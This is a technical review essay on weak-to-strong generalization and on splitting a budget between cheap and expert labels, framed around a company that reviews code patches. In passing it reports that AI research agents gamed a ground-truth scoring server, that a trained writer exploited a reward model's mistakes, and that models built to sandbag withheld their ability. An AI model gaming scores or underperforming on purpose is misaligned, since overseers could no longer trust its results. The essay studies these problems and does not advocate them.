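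The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples. The estimate depends on how confident the supervisor was, how strongly the student preferred one reply, how stable that preference was across prompts and whether the two models agreed. Because there are no correct labels to compare against, the method fits the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

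Bayes's rule combines the two sources. If the supervisor chose B, the probability that A is really better is

P(A | supervisor chose B) = P(chose B | A) · P(A) / [P(chose B | A) · P(A) + P(chose B | B) · P(B)]

Suppose the strong model initially gives A an 80% probability of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On examples like this one, the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. Multiplying these rates by the initial probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for B, so the updated probability of A is 0.32/0.46, or about 70%. The new label still favours A. If the supervisor were more reliable and the rates were 5% and 95%, the probability of A would drop to about 17% and the new label would favour B.

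The student trains on these probabilities, which are made less extreme where the evidence is weak. It should now be a better judge than the original strong model, so the method uses its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the labels. After two rounds, the student answers new questions on its own.

### Uneven transfer to other tasks and models

The agents had developed their methods only on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half that. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial judgements, which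 were much less accurate for code.

The team also tried the Bayes's rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems and a different set of chat preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's initial preferences were too slight to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model had initially given A a probability of 50% instead of 80%, B would have stayed ahead at 64%, and the supervisor's mistake would not have been corrected.

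Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they had it choose A or B without reasoning first. The technical report identifies the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the one that scored 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as the failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the agents' most effective one. The study doesn't include a commercial-scale test of the method that scored 0.97.

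Some methods that agents find on small models also work on larger ones. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents reduced faults such as deception, the best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gap between a four-billion-parameter model and a commercial system is much wider than that. Wen and colleagues note that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiments because the models were too small, so the agents may have rejected ideas that would work well at full scale.

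### A search that needed the right answers

The server scored every attempt against ground truth, and the agents could submit attempts without limit. The agents gamed this scoring in ways the researchers hadn't predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But even without gaming, the agents benefited from the scores, because they could drop whatever failed and build on whatever worked.

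The company can't run such a search on its patches. Calculating a PGR takes correct labels, both to score the student and to train the ceiling model, and if the company had enough of them, it could simply train on them. It could instead borrow a method from a task where the answers are known, since the finished method needs only weak labels. The results on mathematics, code and Sonnet 4 are much better evidence of how well a borrowed method would work than the 0.97 is. On code, one of the two leading methods helped and the other did harm, and the company couldn't tell whether its borrowed method was helping or harming without paying experts to label at least some patches.

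Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against ground truth many times during development. To guard against overfitting, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and testing the results on new ones.

Anthropic chose this problem partly because a method that worked across many tasks could help train agents to make fuzzier research judgments, such as whether a project is worth doing. Researchers would then depend on the method transferring to tasks where they can't calculate a PGR.

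### Do people make the same kinds of mistakes?

In all these experiments a small model stands in for a person, and the analogy is weakest in the kinds of mistakes the two make. Large models learn from so much human writing that they will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, but they have had much less practice at predicting small models. If students outperform small supervisors because those supervisors are hard to imitate, human supervisors may get worse results.

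Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying. They added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

They also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. When the errors were on the longest examples, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's errors. Engineers with three minutes per patch may well make similar mistakes, since they are more likely to miss a flaw in a patch that is long or involves several files. A student could learn that pattern without learning anything about security. Other human mistakes, such as the misreadings behind some of the disagreements over research proposals, are closer to random,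 and a student might average them out. The proportion of each kind probably varies a lot between tasks.

Another difference is that the strong models may have seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues tested whether this exposure was necessary by using image models. An older classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a stronger model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require a student that has already seen the answers, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

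Neither Burns et al. nor Wen et al. used human supervisors, though Burns et al. suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model to see whether the results are similar. The company could run a test closer to its own problem by training one model on three-minute labels and another on one-hour labels, then testing both on patches that engineers had reviewed for a full hour. But 500 hours of review would cover only about ten vulnerable patches, too few to show reliably whether the model trained on three-minute labels had learned to find what the hurried reviewers missed.

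## Splitting a fixed budget between cheap and expert labels

The company doesn't have to choose between three-minute reviews and one-hour reviews. It can buy some of each, train a model on both, and look for the mixture that produces the most accurate model for 500 hours of engineers' time. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice in 2024. The budget B is

B = n_expert · p_expert + n_weak · p_weak

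where n is the number of labels of each kind and p is the price of one. The problem is to choose the two quantities and a training method so that the trained model is as accurate as possible on new examples. Each extra expert label means giving up p_expert/p_weak weak ones. The formula leaves out the cost of computing, which is reasonable when a single label can take an hour of an expert's time.

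### How the experiment worked

Mallen and Belrose used seven standard sets of language questions in yes-or-no form. In one, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a proposed ending fits a short description. The test sets had equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%.

The datasets' own answers served as expert labels. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model trained on 8,000 correct answers for each task. The budget doesn't include the cost of those answers, which is fair if the small model represents a person who already has some skill. But a developer who built a cheap labeller this way would have to pay for the answers, which at full price would cost about twice the largest budget in the main comparison.

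The student was Llama-3 8B. The study priced an expert label at $1 and a weak label usually at $0.10. These prices are notional and only set the ratio between the two, since the study is aimed at problems where an expert label costs far more than a dollar.

In the basic method, the student trains first on weak labels and then on expert labels for different questions. In each stage, the researchers set aside some labels to decide when to stop training, and these also count towards the budget. Training ends after four checks in a row without a clear improvement, and the researchers keep the best version. The checks in the first stage rely on weak labels, so the second stage has to correct any mistakes the student has copied from them.

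### Why the best split depends on the budget

The best split between weak and expert labels changed as the budget grew. Up to $64, the student did best when the whole budget went on weak labels. Between $256 and $512, many weak labels plus some expert ones beat either kind alone. From $1,024, buying only expert labels worked best. Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. They give only approximate boundaries and assign no regime to budgets between $64 and $256.

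A rough calculation shows how ten weak labels can be worth more than one expert label. A correct answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information. If a label is wrong with probability *e*, and the mistakes are random, it carries at most

I = 1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits. A label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits, so ten of them carry up to 1.2 bits, slightly more than the expert label that costs the same. At 60% accuracy, ten weak labels carry only about 0.3 bits and the expert label is the better purchase. At 80%, they carry about 2.8 bits.

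With a budget of only $64, the student still has much to learn from the weak labels, so each one generally helps. But the small model that produces them makes systematic mistakes. After several hundred labels, the student has learned most of what they offer, and further ones mainly repeat the same information and mistakes. At that point, a dollar spent on expert labels improves the student more. Once a developer can afford enough expert labels to bring the student close to its best performance, the student no longer needs weak labels to get started.

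### What $257 buys

The study's detailed comparison covers three of the tasks, with budgets a dollar higher. At $257, the student did best, scoring 77%, when about 90% of the labels were weak. The average label then costs 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.19, so the budget pays for about 1,350 labels. About 135 of these are expert labels, which account for more than half the spending. Because the study rounds the weak share to the nearest tenth, the number of expert labels could be from about 90 to 165.

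With a budget of $1,025, the basic method did best, at 82%, when 30% of its labels were weak (about 980 expert labels and 420 weak ones). Only 4% of the money went on weak labels, so this is nearly the quality-dominant regime. But a variant of the method also reached 82% when 90% of its labels were weak (roughly 540 expert and 4,850 weak). Since such different splits gave the same score, a developer near the boundary of this regime probably needn't worry much about the exact split.

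The company's position is fairly close to the mixed regime. If an hour-long review counts as a $1 expert label, a three-minute review costs $0.05 and the 500 hours are a $500 budget. If 90% of the reviews were short, the engineers would do about 345 long reviews and 3,100 short ones.

However, about half of the study's tasks had positive answers, whereas perhaps 2% of the patches are vulnerable. The 345 long reviews would then cover about seven vulnerable patches. The short reviews would cover 62, and if they catch a tenth of vulnerabilities, as assumed earlier, they would label six correctly and mislabel the other 56 as secure. The short reviews find twice as many vulnerabilities per hour as the long ones, but these are probably the obvious ones, and the same reviews would train the model to accept the subtle ones.

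### Five training methods compared

Mallen and Belrose compared the basic method with three variants and with a method that uses no training. The table gives accuracy in percent when weak labels cost $0.10 each.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then expert labels | 60 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| Same, with two examples in the prompt | 63 ± 7 | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 | 84 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |
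| Same, with the confidence loss | 59 ± 2 | 69 ± 3 | 76 ± 3 | 82 ± 2 | 86 ± 1 |
| Same, with uncertainty sampling | 60 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 |

The study reports a gain of up to five percentage points from adding examples to the prompt. The largest gain is at the $65 budget, where accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. There is no gain at $257, and the gain is one or two points at the two largest budgets.

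The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. If they describe the spread between individual runs, an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2 points has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the five-point gain is roughly three standard errors and probably real. Uncertainty sampling's two-point lead at $257 is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be luck.

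Each figure is also the best result the method achieved with any split at or below that budget. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to slightly overstate a method's performance. It also requires an answer key, so a developer with a new task would have to guess the split in advance.

The student sees **two examples in the prompt**, each a question with its answer, before every new question in both training and testing. For the patches, the prompt would show two patches marked 0 or 1 and then the one to judge. Mallen and Belrose think this makes the task more salient, so the student more easily picks out the feature being labeled. With few labels, that could spare the student from having to work out what the task is. The benefit would then plausibly shrink as the number of labels grows, but this doesn't explain why it is zero at $257 and two points at $1,025.

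Replacing the weak labels on the two prompt examples with expert ones made little difference, and so did changing the number of examples. The quality of the training labels mattered a great deal, so a developer can use cheap labels in the prompt and save the expert ones for training.

**Uncertainty sampling** has experts label the questions on which the student's probability of "yes" is closest to 50% after the weak stage of training. This helped most when the budget was just large enough to pay for some expert labels. The experts can't start until the weak stage has finished, and someone has to run the student over many unlabelled examples to find the uncertain ones. Later methods, such as the one in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), also spend the expert budget on the examples where a model is least certain.

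The confidence loss, which had helped Burns and colleagues' largest student models, scored one point below the basic method at four of the five budgets and tied with it at the fifth. The loss depends on which examples share a batch (the group the model processes before each update), and limited memory kept batches to eight examples. Such small batches may have added noise, because if half of all examples are positive, a batch of eight contains exactly four positives only 27% of the time.

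Prompting the student with weakly labelled examples, without training it, scored 58% at every budget, not much better than guessing. It was the only method with a result at $5.

A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method is both cheaper and more accurate. Prompting with examples, without training, is on the frontier at the smallest budgets, and uncertainty sampling is on it at the lower end of the mixed regime. Training with two examples in the prompt is the best choice in most other cases. For the company's $500, the study's results would favour either uncertainty sampling or training with two examples in the prompt. They also suggest that combining the two might work better still, though the study didn't test the combination.

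### When weak labels cost more or less

When weak labels cost $0.50 each, the basic method scored 63% on a $257 budget, compared with 77% when they cost $0.10. The version with two examples in the prompt did best at this budget with only expert labels, averaging 73% with a standard deviation of ten points. A developer who could afford only one training run might therefore get a model not much better than one trained mostly on weak labels. With $1,025, every training method did best with expert labels alone.

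At $0.01 per weak label, $17 buys up to 1,700 labels. With this budget, the basic method reached 70%, or 75% with examples in the prompt. It had reached the same scores with $65 and up to 650 labels at the higher price, so the additional thousand or so labels seem to have added nothing. The confidence loss did benefit from more data. Its score rose from 69% at $17 to 75% at $65, which buys up to 6,500 weak labels at the lower price.

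More accurate weak labels also change the best split. When Mallen and Belrose replaced the weak labeller with a model eight times larger, weak labels alone worked better, and the advantage of mixing them with expert labels was smaller.

### Larger students need fewer labels

Larger students should need fewer labels if pretraining has given them more of the relevant knowledge. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU exam questions with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. With either 256 or 1,024 expert labels, they elicited most of what Llama-3 70B knew but could not reliably elicit what Llama-3 8B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

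On the study's price scale, ten labels cost $10. The researchers couldn't find a number of labels small enough to take GPT-4o-mini out of the quality-dominant regime. If this pattern holds, cheap labels become less useful as models improve, because a developer can afford enough expert labels on a small budget.

The comparison is confounded, and Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak. GPT-4o-mini had already been trained beyond pretraining, possibly on similar questions, and OpenAI's service may add its own improvements. GPT-4o-mini also answered with its existing output layer, while the Llama models started with a new, randomly initialised one and had to use some of their labels to learn how to express an answer. Donoway and colleagues warn that this kind of format learning can produce rapid early gains that have little to do with ability at the task.

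Ten labels could be enough if the model already knows the rules that might fit the task. Suppose it knows 64 such rules, all equally likely. If each yes-or-no label rules out half of the remaining rules, six labels leave only one. A single surprising label that only one rule predicts would also identify that rule. It would supply six bits of information about the rule, while a label with two equally likely answers supplies one.

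Teaching is more expensive, because the examples have to cover whatever the model doesn't know. In another simplified model from Donoway and colleagues, a task involves *n* equally common concepts, and the learner must see each at least once. The expected number of examples is

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If the company's model had to learn 50 unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability, this would come to about 225 vulnerable patches. If 2% of patches are vulnerable, the engineers would need to review about 11,250 patches in full to find them, more than the company has. If the model already knew the 50 kinds and only had to learn that the labels were about security, a few examples might be enough. The best way to split the budget therefore depends heavily on what the model already knows, which the company can't observe before training.

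Work on newer models is consistent with this account, though it mostly measures things other than label counts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that the share of the performance gap closed follows an S-shaped curve as the number of trainable parameters grows, including in reasoning models. *Bits That Count* found that how much information the trainable parameters can hold predicts when fine-tuning methods that train few parameters fall behind full fine-tuning. Mallen and Belrose used one such method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA is probably adequate for eliciting a skill the model already has, but it could limit a developer who has thousands of labels and needs to teach the model a new skill.

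### Real labels at real prices

The weak labels in the main study came from a small model, and the prices were invented. Several later studies used labels from people, mostly in content moderation, where large companies pay for both cheap and expert labels.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5.2 with labels from crowd workers for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The workers' labels cost 8.3 cents each, roughly 77 times as much as the model's, which cost about 0.1 cents. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and scored them by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and other comments equal weight. The table shows the classifier that gained most from the model's labels and the one that did worse with them.

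| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of model labels than on the crowd workers' labels, and the model labels cost about a tenth as much. The trade-off in the budget formula doesn't apply here, because the more expensive labels weren't clearly more accurate. Each of the workers' training labels came from one person, and workers who judged the same comments agreed only moderately. On 120 test comments, a specialist agreed with the workers' majority verdict 88% of the time. The workers' labels are better described as expensive weak labels, and a developer has no reason to mix them with a cheaper source that is just as good.

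How the researchers posed the question to the model also mattered. In one version, GPT-5.2 first decided whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. In the other, it made a single overall judgement. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050. With nearly 25,000, the two versions differed by at most 0.021. Rewriting the question costs almost nothing and seems to help most when labels are scarce.

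Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's cheap labels were more often confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their mistakes came with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on the workers' labels. A company that sends only uncertain cases to its engineers would therefore miss more of the errors if it used GPT-5.2's labels.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports a trade-off closer to the one in the formula. With 1,497 labels of each kind, classifiers trained on human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on a language model's labels. Using 7.6 times as many model labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the entire automated process cost less than 70 cents.

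*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) tested what happens when a classifier learns from both sources, which neither of these comparisons did. The researchers used three collections of hate speech. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on one collection and adapted it to another, for all six possible pairings. LLaMA-3 8B labelled posts from the new collection, and BERT trained on the labels it was confident about. The researchers then added human labels in batches of 200, up to 2,000, and replaced LLaMA's label wherever a human one was available.

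The score is how often BERT ranked a hateful post above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Without adaptation, the average was 0.672. LLaMA's labels raised it to 0.861, and the best combination with 2,000 human labels reached 0.914. Depending on the pairing, the combined approach needed between 200 and 800 human labels to beat the best method that used none. In most pairings, even 2,000 human labels alone did worse than that method.

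This supports buying both cheap and expert labels, at least for mid-sized budgets. But Shubeli and colleagues treated LLaMA's labels as free, and used test scores to pick the best combination for each pairing. LLaMA, their weak labeller, was also much larger than the student, BERT, so its labels probably added knowledge that BERT lacked. The company instead hopes to elicit knowledge from a model that may already have more of it than the hurried reviewers do.

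### Beyond yes-or-no answers

Mallen and Belrose tested only classification and expect open-ended tasks to be harder. A model that writes a research plan has far more possible outputs than one that answers yes or no, and the good ones may never appear during training.

Some open-ended tasks seem to need few examples. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a language model learned to state customers' needs the way professional analysts do. Its performance improved as the training set grew from 75 to 600 examples and then levelled off, although over 1,500 were available. Drawing the 600 examples from four product categories instead of ten made little difference, which suggests the model was learning a way of writing rather than facts about the products.

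Another approach teaches a model to state how confident it is in its answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni and colleagues (2026) came close to the best achievable result with 1,000 labels marking answers as correct or incorrect, about 0.18% of the full set. An earlier version, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), explains that the model first trains on how consistent its answers are, which requires no human labels. The model then trains on the correctness labels to bring its stated confidence into line with its actual accuracy. The budget study followed the same sequence, but used weak labels in the first stage.

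Reinforcement learning on work that is hard to judge has needed far more expert input. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write experiment plans for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert and wrote a detailed review and a score for each plan it received. Training directly on its scores used on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the plans' average score by 18 points.

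To use fewer expert reviews, Ye and Benton trained a copy of the smaller model to imitate the expert's reviews and used its scores as rewards. As the writer improved, it began exploiting the copy's mistakes, so the researchers regularly collected new expert reviews and retrained the copy. With this method, the writer achieved the full 18-point gain with a tenth of the expert reviews. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories and recovered about 80% of the possible gain with as little as a twentieth of the reviews, or all of it with a third.

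Cutting expert reviews to a tenth is a large reduction, but many are still needed. Even the lighter version for Haiku began with 3,000 expert reviews and added 1,500 each time the researchers retrained the copy. At ten minutes per plan, about the time each one took in the study of safety proposals, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. A human expert might also be less consistent than Opus. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

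The copy did as well when it learned from the review's written comments alone as when it learned from both the comments and the scores. When it learned from the scores alone, the writer began to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round. The budget formula counts labels but doesn't account for how much information each one contains. An engineer who has spent an hour on a patch could take a few more minutes to write a few sentences about what they checked and why the patch is or isn't safe, and those sentences might teach the model far more than the verdict.

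### Rare mistakes and withheld knowledge

Accuracy in the high eighties is respectable on a balanced test but not much use for the patches. Suppose the company's $500 buys a model that correctly classifies 80% of vulnerable patches and 80% of secure ones. Among 10,000 patches, 200 of them vulnerable, it would catch 160 vulnerable patches and wrongly flag 1,960 secure ones. The engineers would have 2,120 patches to check and would still miss 40 vulnerable ones.

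Mallen and Belrose couldn't test methods that aim for more than 99% accuracy, because their benchmarks contain too many errors. They think such a target could shift the best split in either direction. Expert labels might matter more because they settle difficult borderline cases, or less if a model that reliable already represents the task so clearly that almost any labels would bring it out. For software that attackers will examine closely, this accuracy range matters most, and there is little evidence about it.

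The budget study also assumes that the model will use what it knows once training has made the task clear. A model that withholds its knowledge could behave differently. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in models built to underperform, though they say longer-term use of this technique needs more research. The company would need a demonstration it knew to be correct, and even the hour-long reviews might not provide one for the subtlest vulnerabilities.

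## Choosing which items experts should label

If the company can pay for some hour-long reviews, it must decide which patches get them. Choosing at random is simple, but it uses many expert hours on patches the model already labels correctly. Uncertainty sampling sends experts the items for which the model's predictions are least certain. Mallen and Belrose got a small gain from it, which could have been due to chance. The best rule also depends on how the labels will be used, because one that works well for testing can work poorly for training.

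### Letting the model label what it is sure of

Suppose a company has to mark 10,000 comments as hostile or harmless and can tolerate a few mistakes. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic let a model label the items it is confident about and send the rest to experts. The model gives each item an uncertainty score U, and the final label depends on a threshold *u*:

label = expert's label if U ≥ u, model's label if U < u

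To set the threshold, experts first label a random sample. For each possible threshold, the company counts the sampled items that the model would have labelled itself and got wrong. It uses that count to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate for the whole collection, and picks the highest threshold at which the bound stays below its target.

Suppose the target error rate is 5%, the confidence level is 95% and the sample has 500 comments. With a threshold of 0.1, the model labels 6,000 of the 10,000 comments and mislabels ten of those in the sample. The estimated error rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.4%, so the threshold is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.2, the model mislabels 20 sampled comments. The estimate of 4% is still below the target, but the upper bound is about 5.8%, so the threshold is too high. If the company chooses 0.1, experts label the 4,000 comments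 the model is uncertain about and the roughly 300 sampled comments it is confident about, which saves 57% of the expert labels.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the guarantee as follows. With probability at least 1 − ε,

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, Ỹᵢ) ≤ α

where Yᵢ is the expert's label for item *i*, Ỹᵢ is the final label, ℓ is the cost of a mismatch, α is the target error and ε is the accepted chance of failure. The formula treats experts as always right, so it really limits disagreement with the experts.

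An average error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If 2% of the company's patches are vulnerable, a model that calls every patch secure is wrong only 2% of the time and could easily meet a 4% target. A stricter target takes far more expert time. Even if the engineers spent all 500 hours on randomly chosen patches and found no model mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.6%. The model could still be wrong about 60 patches, a number equal to almost a third of the vulnerable ones, and the engineers would have no hours left to review the patches it was unsure about.

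### When the model's confidence is misleading

When the model's confidence scores are misleading, experts have to label more comments, but the guarantee still holds because the bound comes from the experts' random sample rather than the scores. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of the comments. If all its mistakes are in the fifth it is least confident about, it can safely label the other 80%. It can label only about a third before the upper bound passes 5% if the mistakes are spread evenly over the scores.

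Only the order of the confidence scores matters for the threshold. A model that reports 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time does no harm if its more confident answers are still more often correct. The problem arises when a model gives high confidence scores to a particular kind of item that it often gets wrong, such as sarcastic comments. Lowering every score by the same amount won't fix this, but the company could use some expert labels to find the problem group and lower the confidence scores for that group.

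The guarantee also applies only to a fixed collection, as *HyPAC* (2026) points out, so a threshold set on this month's patches may not be safe next month. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) handles a continuous stream of items that may change over time, in its case cells to be labelled by type. Experts keep reviewing randomly chosen cases, and the error guarantees cover both the whole stream and the cases that no expert reviewed. The second guarantee is useful because an overall error rate of 5% across 10,000 comments could mean 500 mistakes among the 6,000 the model labelled, which is 8.3% of them.

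### Measuring a model with cheap and expert ratings

A company that wants to know how often its AI writes good patches doesn't need a reliable label for each one, only a reliable average. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a weak rater and a strong one. The weak rater scores every item, and the strong rater scores some of them. The estimate is the average of

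G + (H − G) · ξ/π

where G is the weak rating, H is the strong rating, π is the chance that an item gets a strong rating, and ξ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the strong rater checks a quarter of the items, each correction counts four times, to stand in for similar items that only the weak rater saw. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the weak rater is, but a bad weak rater makes it noisier.

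If every item has the same chance of a strong rating, the best chance is

π = √[(c_weak/c_strong) · M / (V − M)]

Here c is the cost of a rating, M is the weak rater's mean squared error and V is the variance of the strong ratings. Suppose half the patches are good, the weak rater is wrong about 10% of them and a weak rating costs a tenth as much as a strong one. Then V is 0.25, M is 0.1 and the strong rater should check about 26% of the patches. This costs about 77% as much as using only strong ratings to reach the same precision. If a weak rating costs a hundredth as much as a strong one, the best share to check falls to 8% and the total cost falls to about half that of using only strong ratings.

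When M is close to V or above it, the weak rater isn't worth paying for. For example, the company's three-minute checks give the right verdict for 98.2% of patches, so M is 0.018. But only 2% of patches are vulnerable, so V is just 0.0196. Using the checks to estimate the share of vulnerable patches would cost about 4% more than using hour-long reviews alone, even at the best rate.

The company can do better if it knows where the weak rater tends to fail. The best probability of getting a strong rating for a patch is then proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a patch with four times the expected squared error of another should get a strong rating twice as often. Patches that look easy still need some chance of a strong rating, because otherwise nothing would correct the weak rater's confident mistakes.

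Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots' replies. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, to within a typical error of five percentage points, using about 40% of the budget that the strong rater would have needed alone. The strong rater was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each comparison, so the result doesn't directly show how much human time the method would save. They took the method's settings from comparisons between other chatbots. When they estimated the settings from the first 200 examples instead, the improvement was smaller.

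In a test using human labels of whether an answer was correct and supported by its source, choosing items by uncertainty did little better than random choice. A version given the weak rater's actual errors often did much better, so the main weakness was the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. A fixed sampling rate beat strong ratings alone in all the paper's experiments, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who doesn't trust those estimates.

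### One label per item when comparing two models

The company might instead want to know which of two models is better at classifying patches. When labels are unreliable, evaluators often collect several for each test item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items is usually more likely to identify the better model than collecting several labels for each of fewer items.

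Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, so the vote does improve the labels. But label errors shrink the measured gap between the two models. If the true gap is ε and a label is right with probability *q*, the expected gap on the test is

(2q − 1) · ε

The measured gap is 0.6ε with single labels and 0.792ε with votes of three, an improvement of 32%. But using three labels per item leaves a third as many items, which raises the random error by 73% (a factor of √3). The improvement from votes of three can never exceed 50%, so it can't make up for the lost items.

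Suppose two models are 80% and 85% accurate, they make their mistakes independently, and the budget is 1,500 labels. The better model wins about 98% of the time with one label on each of 1,500 items, and about 95% of the time with a vote among three labels on each of 500 items. Voting is about three times as likely to pick the wrong model. The proof that single labels work better covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller ones.

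The theorem compares different numbers of labels from the same group of labellers, who must be right more often than wrong on every item. It doesn't show that three-minute reviews are better than hour-long ones. If a three-minute review catches a tenth of vulnerabilities, the condition fails on vulnerable patches, and a majority of three independent reviews would catch only about 3% of them. Single short reviews would also mislead, because a model would lose marks for correctly reporting subtle vulnerabilities that the reviewer missed. Dorner and Hardt exclude cases like this, where label errors favour the worse model. They also make an exception when unlabelled items are expensive or when the company needs a model's exact accuracy rather than a ranking.

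### Why training can need cleaner labels

Random errors in test labels shrink the measured gap between two models, but they don't change which one is ahead on average. But during training, a model learns from the labels, so enough wrong ones can teach it the wrong thing. Whether a second label for a training item is worth buying therefore depends on the noise, the task and the learning algorithm.

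Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, another label for an old example became more valuable than a new example. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, found that relabelling everything leaves a language model with too little data, but relabelling selected examples is worthwhile. Reserving part of the budget to check labels that differed from the trained model's predictions worked at least as well as the alternatives.

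The company could likewise give its hour-long reviews to patches where the model's verdict differs from the three-minute reviewer's. This would work well for careless mistakes. But if the model has learned the hurried reviewers' blind spots, it will miss the same subtle vulnerabilities, and those patches won't get an hour-long review.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

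*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that choosing the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be a mistake, because a student filters out some of a supervisor's errors and learns others.

Labels from a less accurate expert can train a better model. For example, suppose two engineers score patches for risk. The first has a mean squared error of 1, all of it from scoring long patches too low. The second has a mean squared error of 4, from scoring patches too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon. A student model that sees only the code can learn the first engineer's bias about length, but it can't learn the second engineer's bias because the code doesn't show the time of day. With enough examples, the second engineer's errors average out.

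The company can't identify the better teacher just by running both supervisors on more unlabelled patches. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that look identical until someone supplies correct answers. Each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisors' labels are the same in both worlds:

supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

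The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and −(u/2 + v) in world B. Because the features are independent and their squares are always 1, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference from the correct answer. In world A, supervisor 1 differs from the correct answer by 1.5u + z, so its mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

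| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
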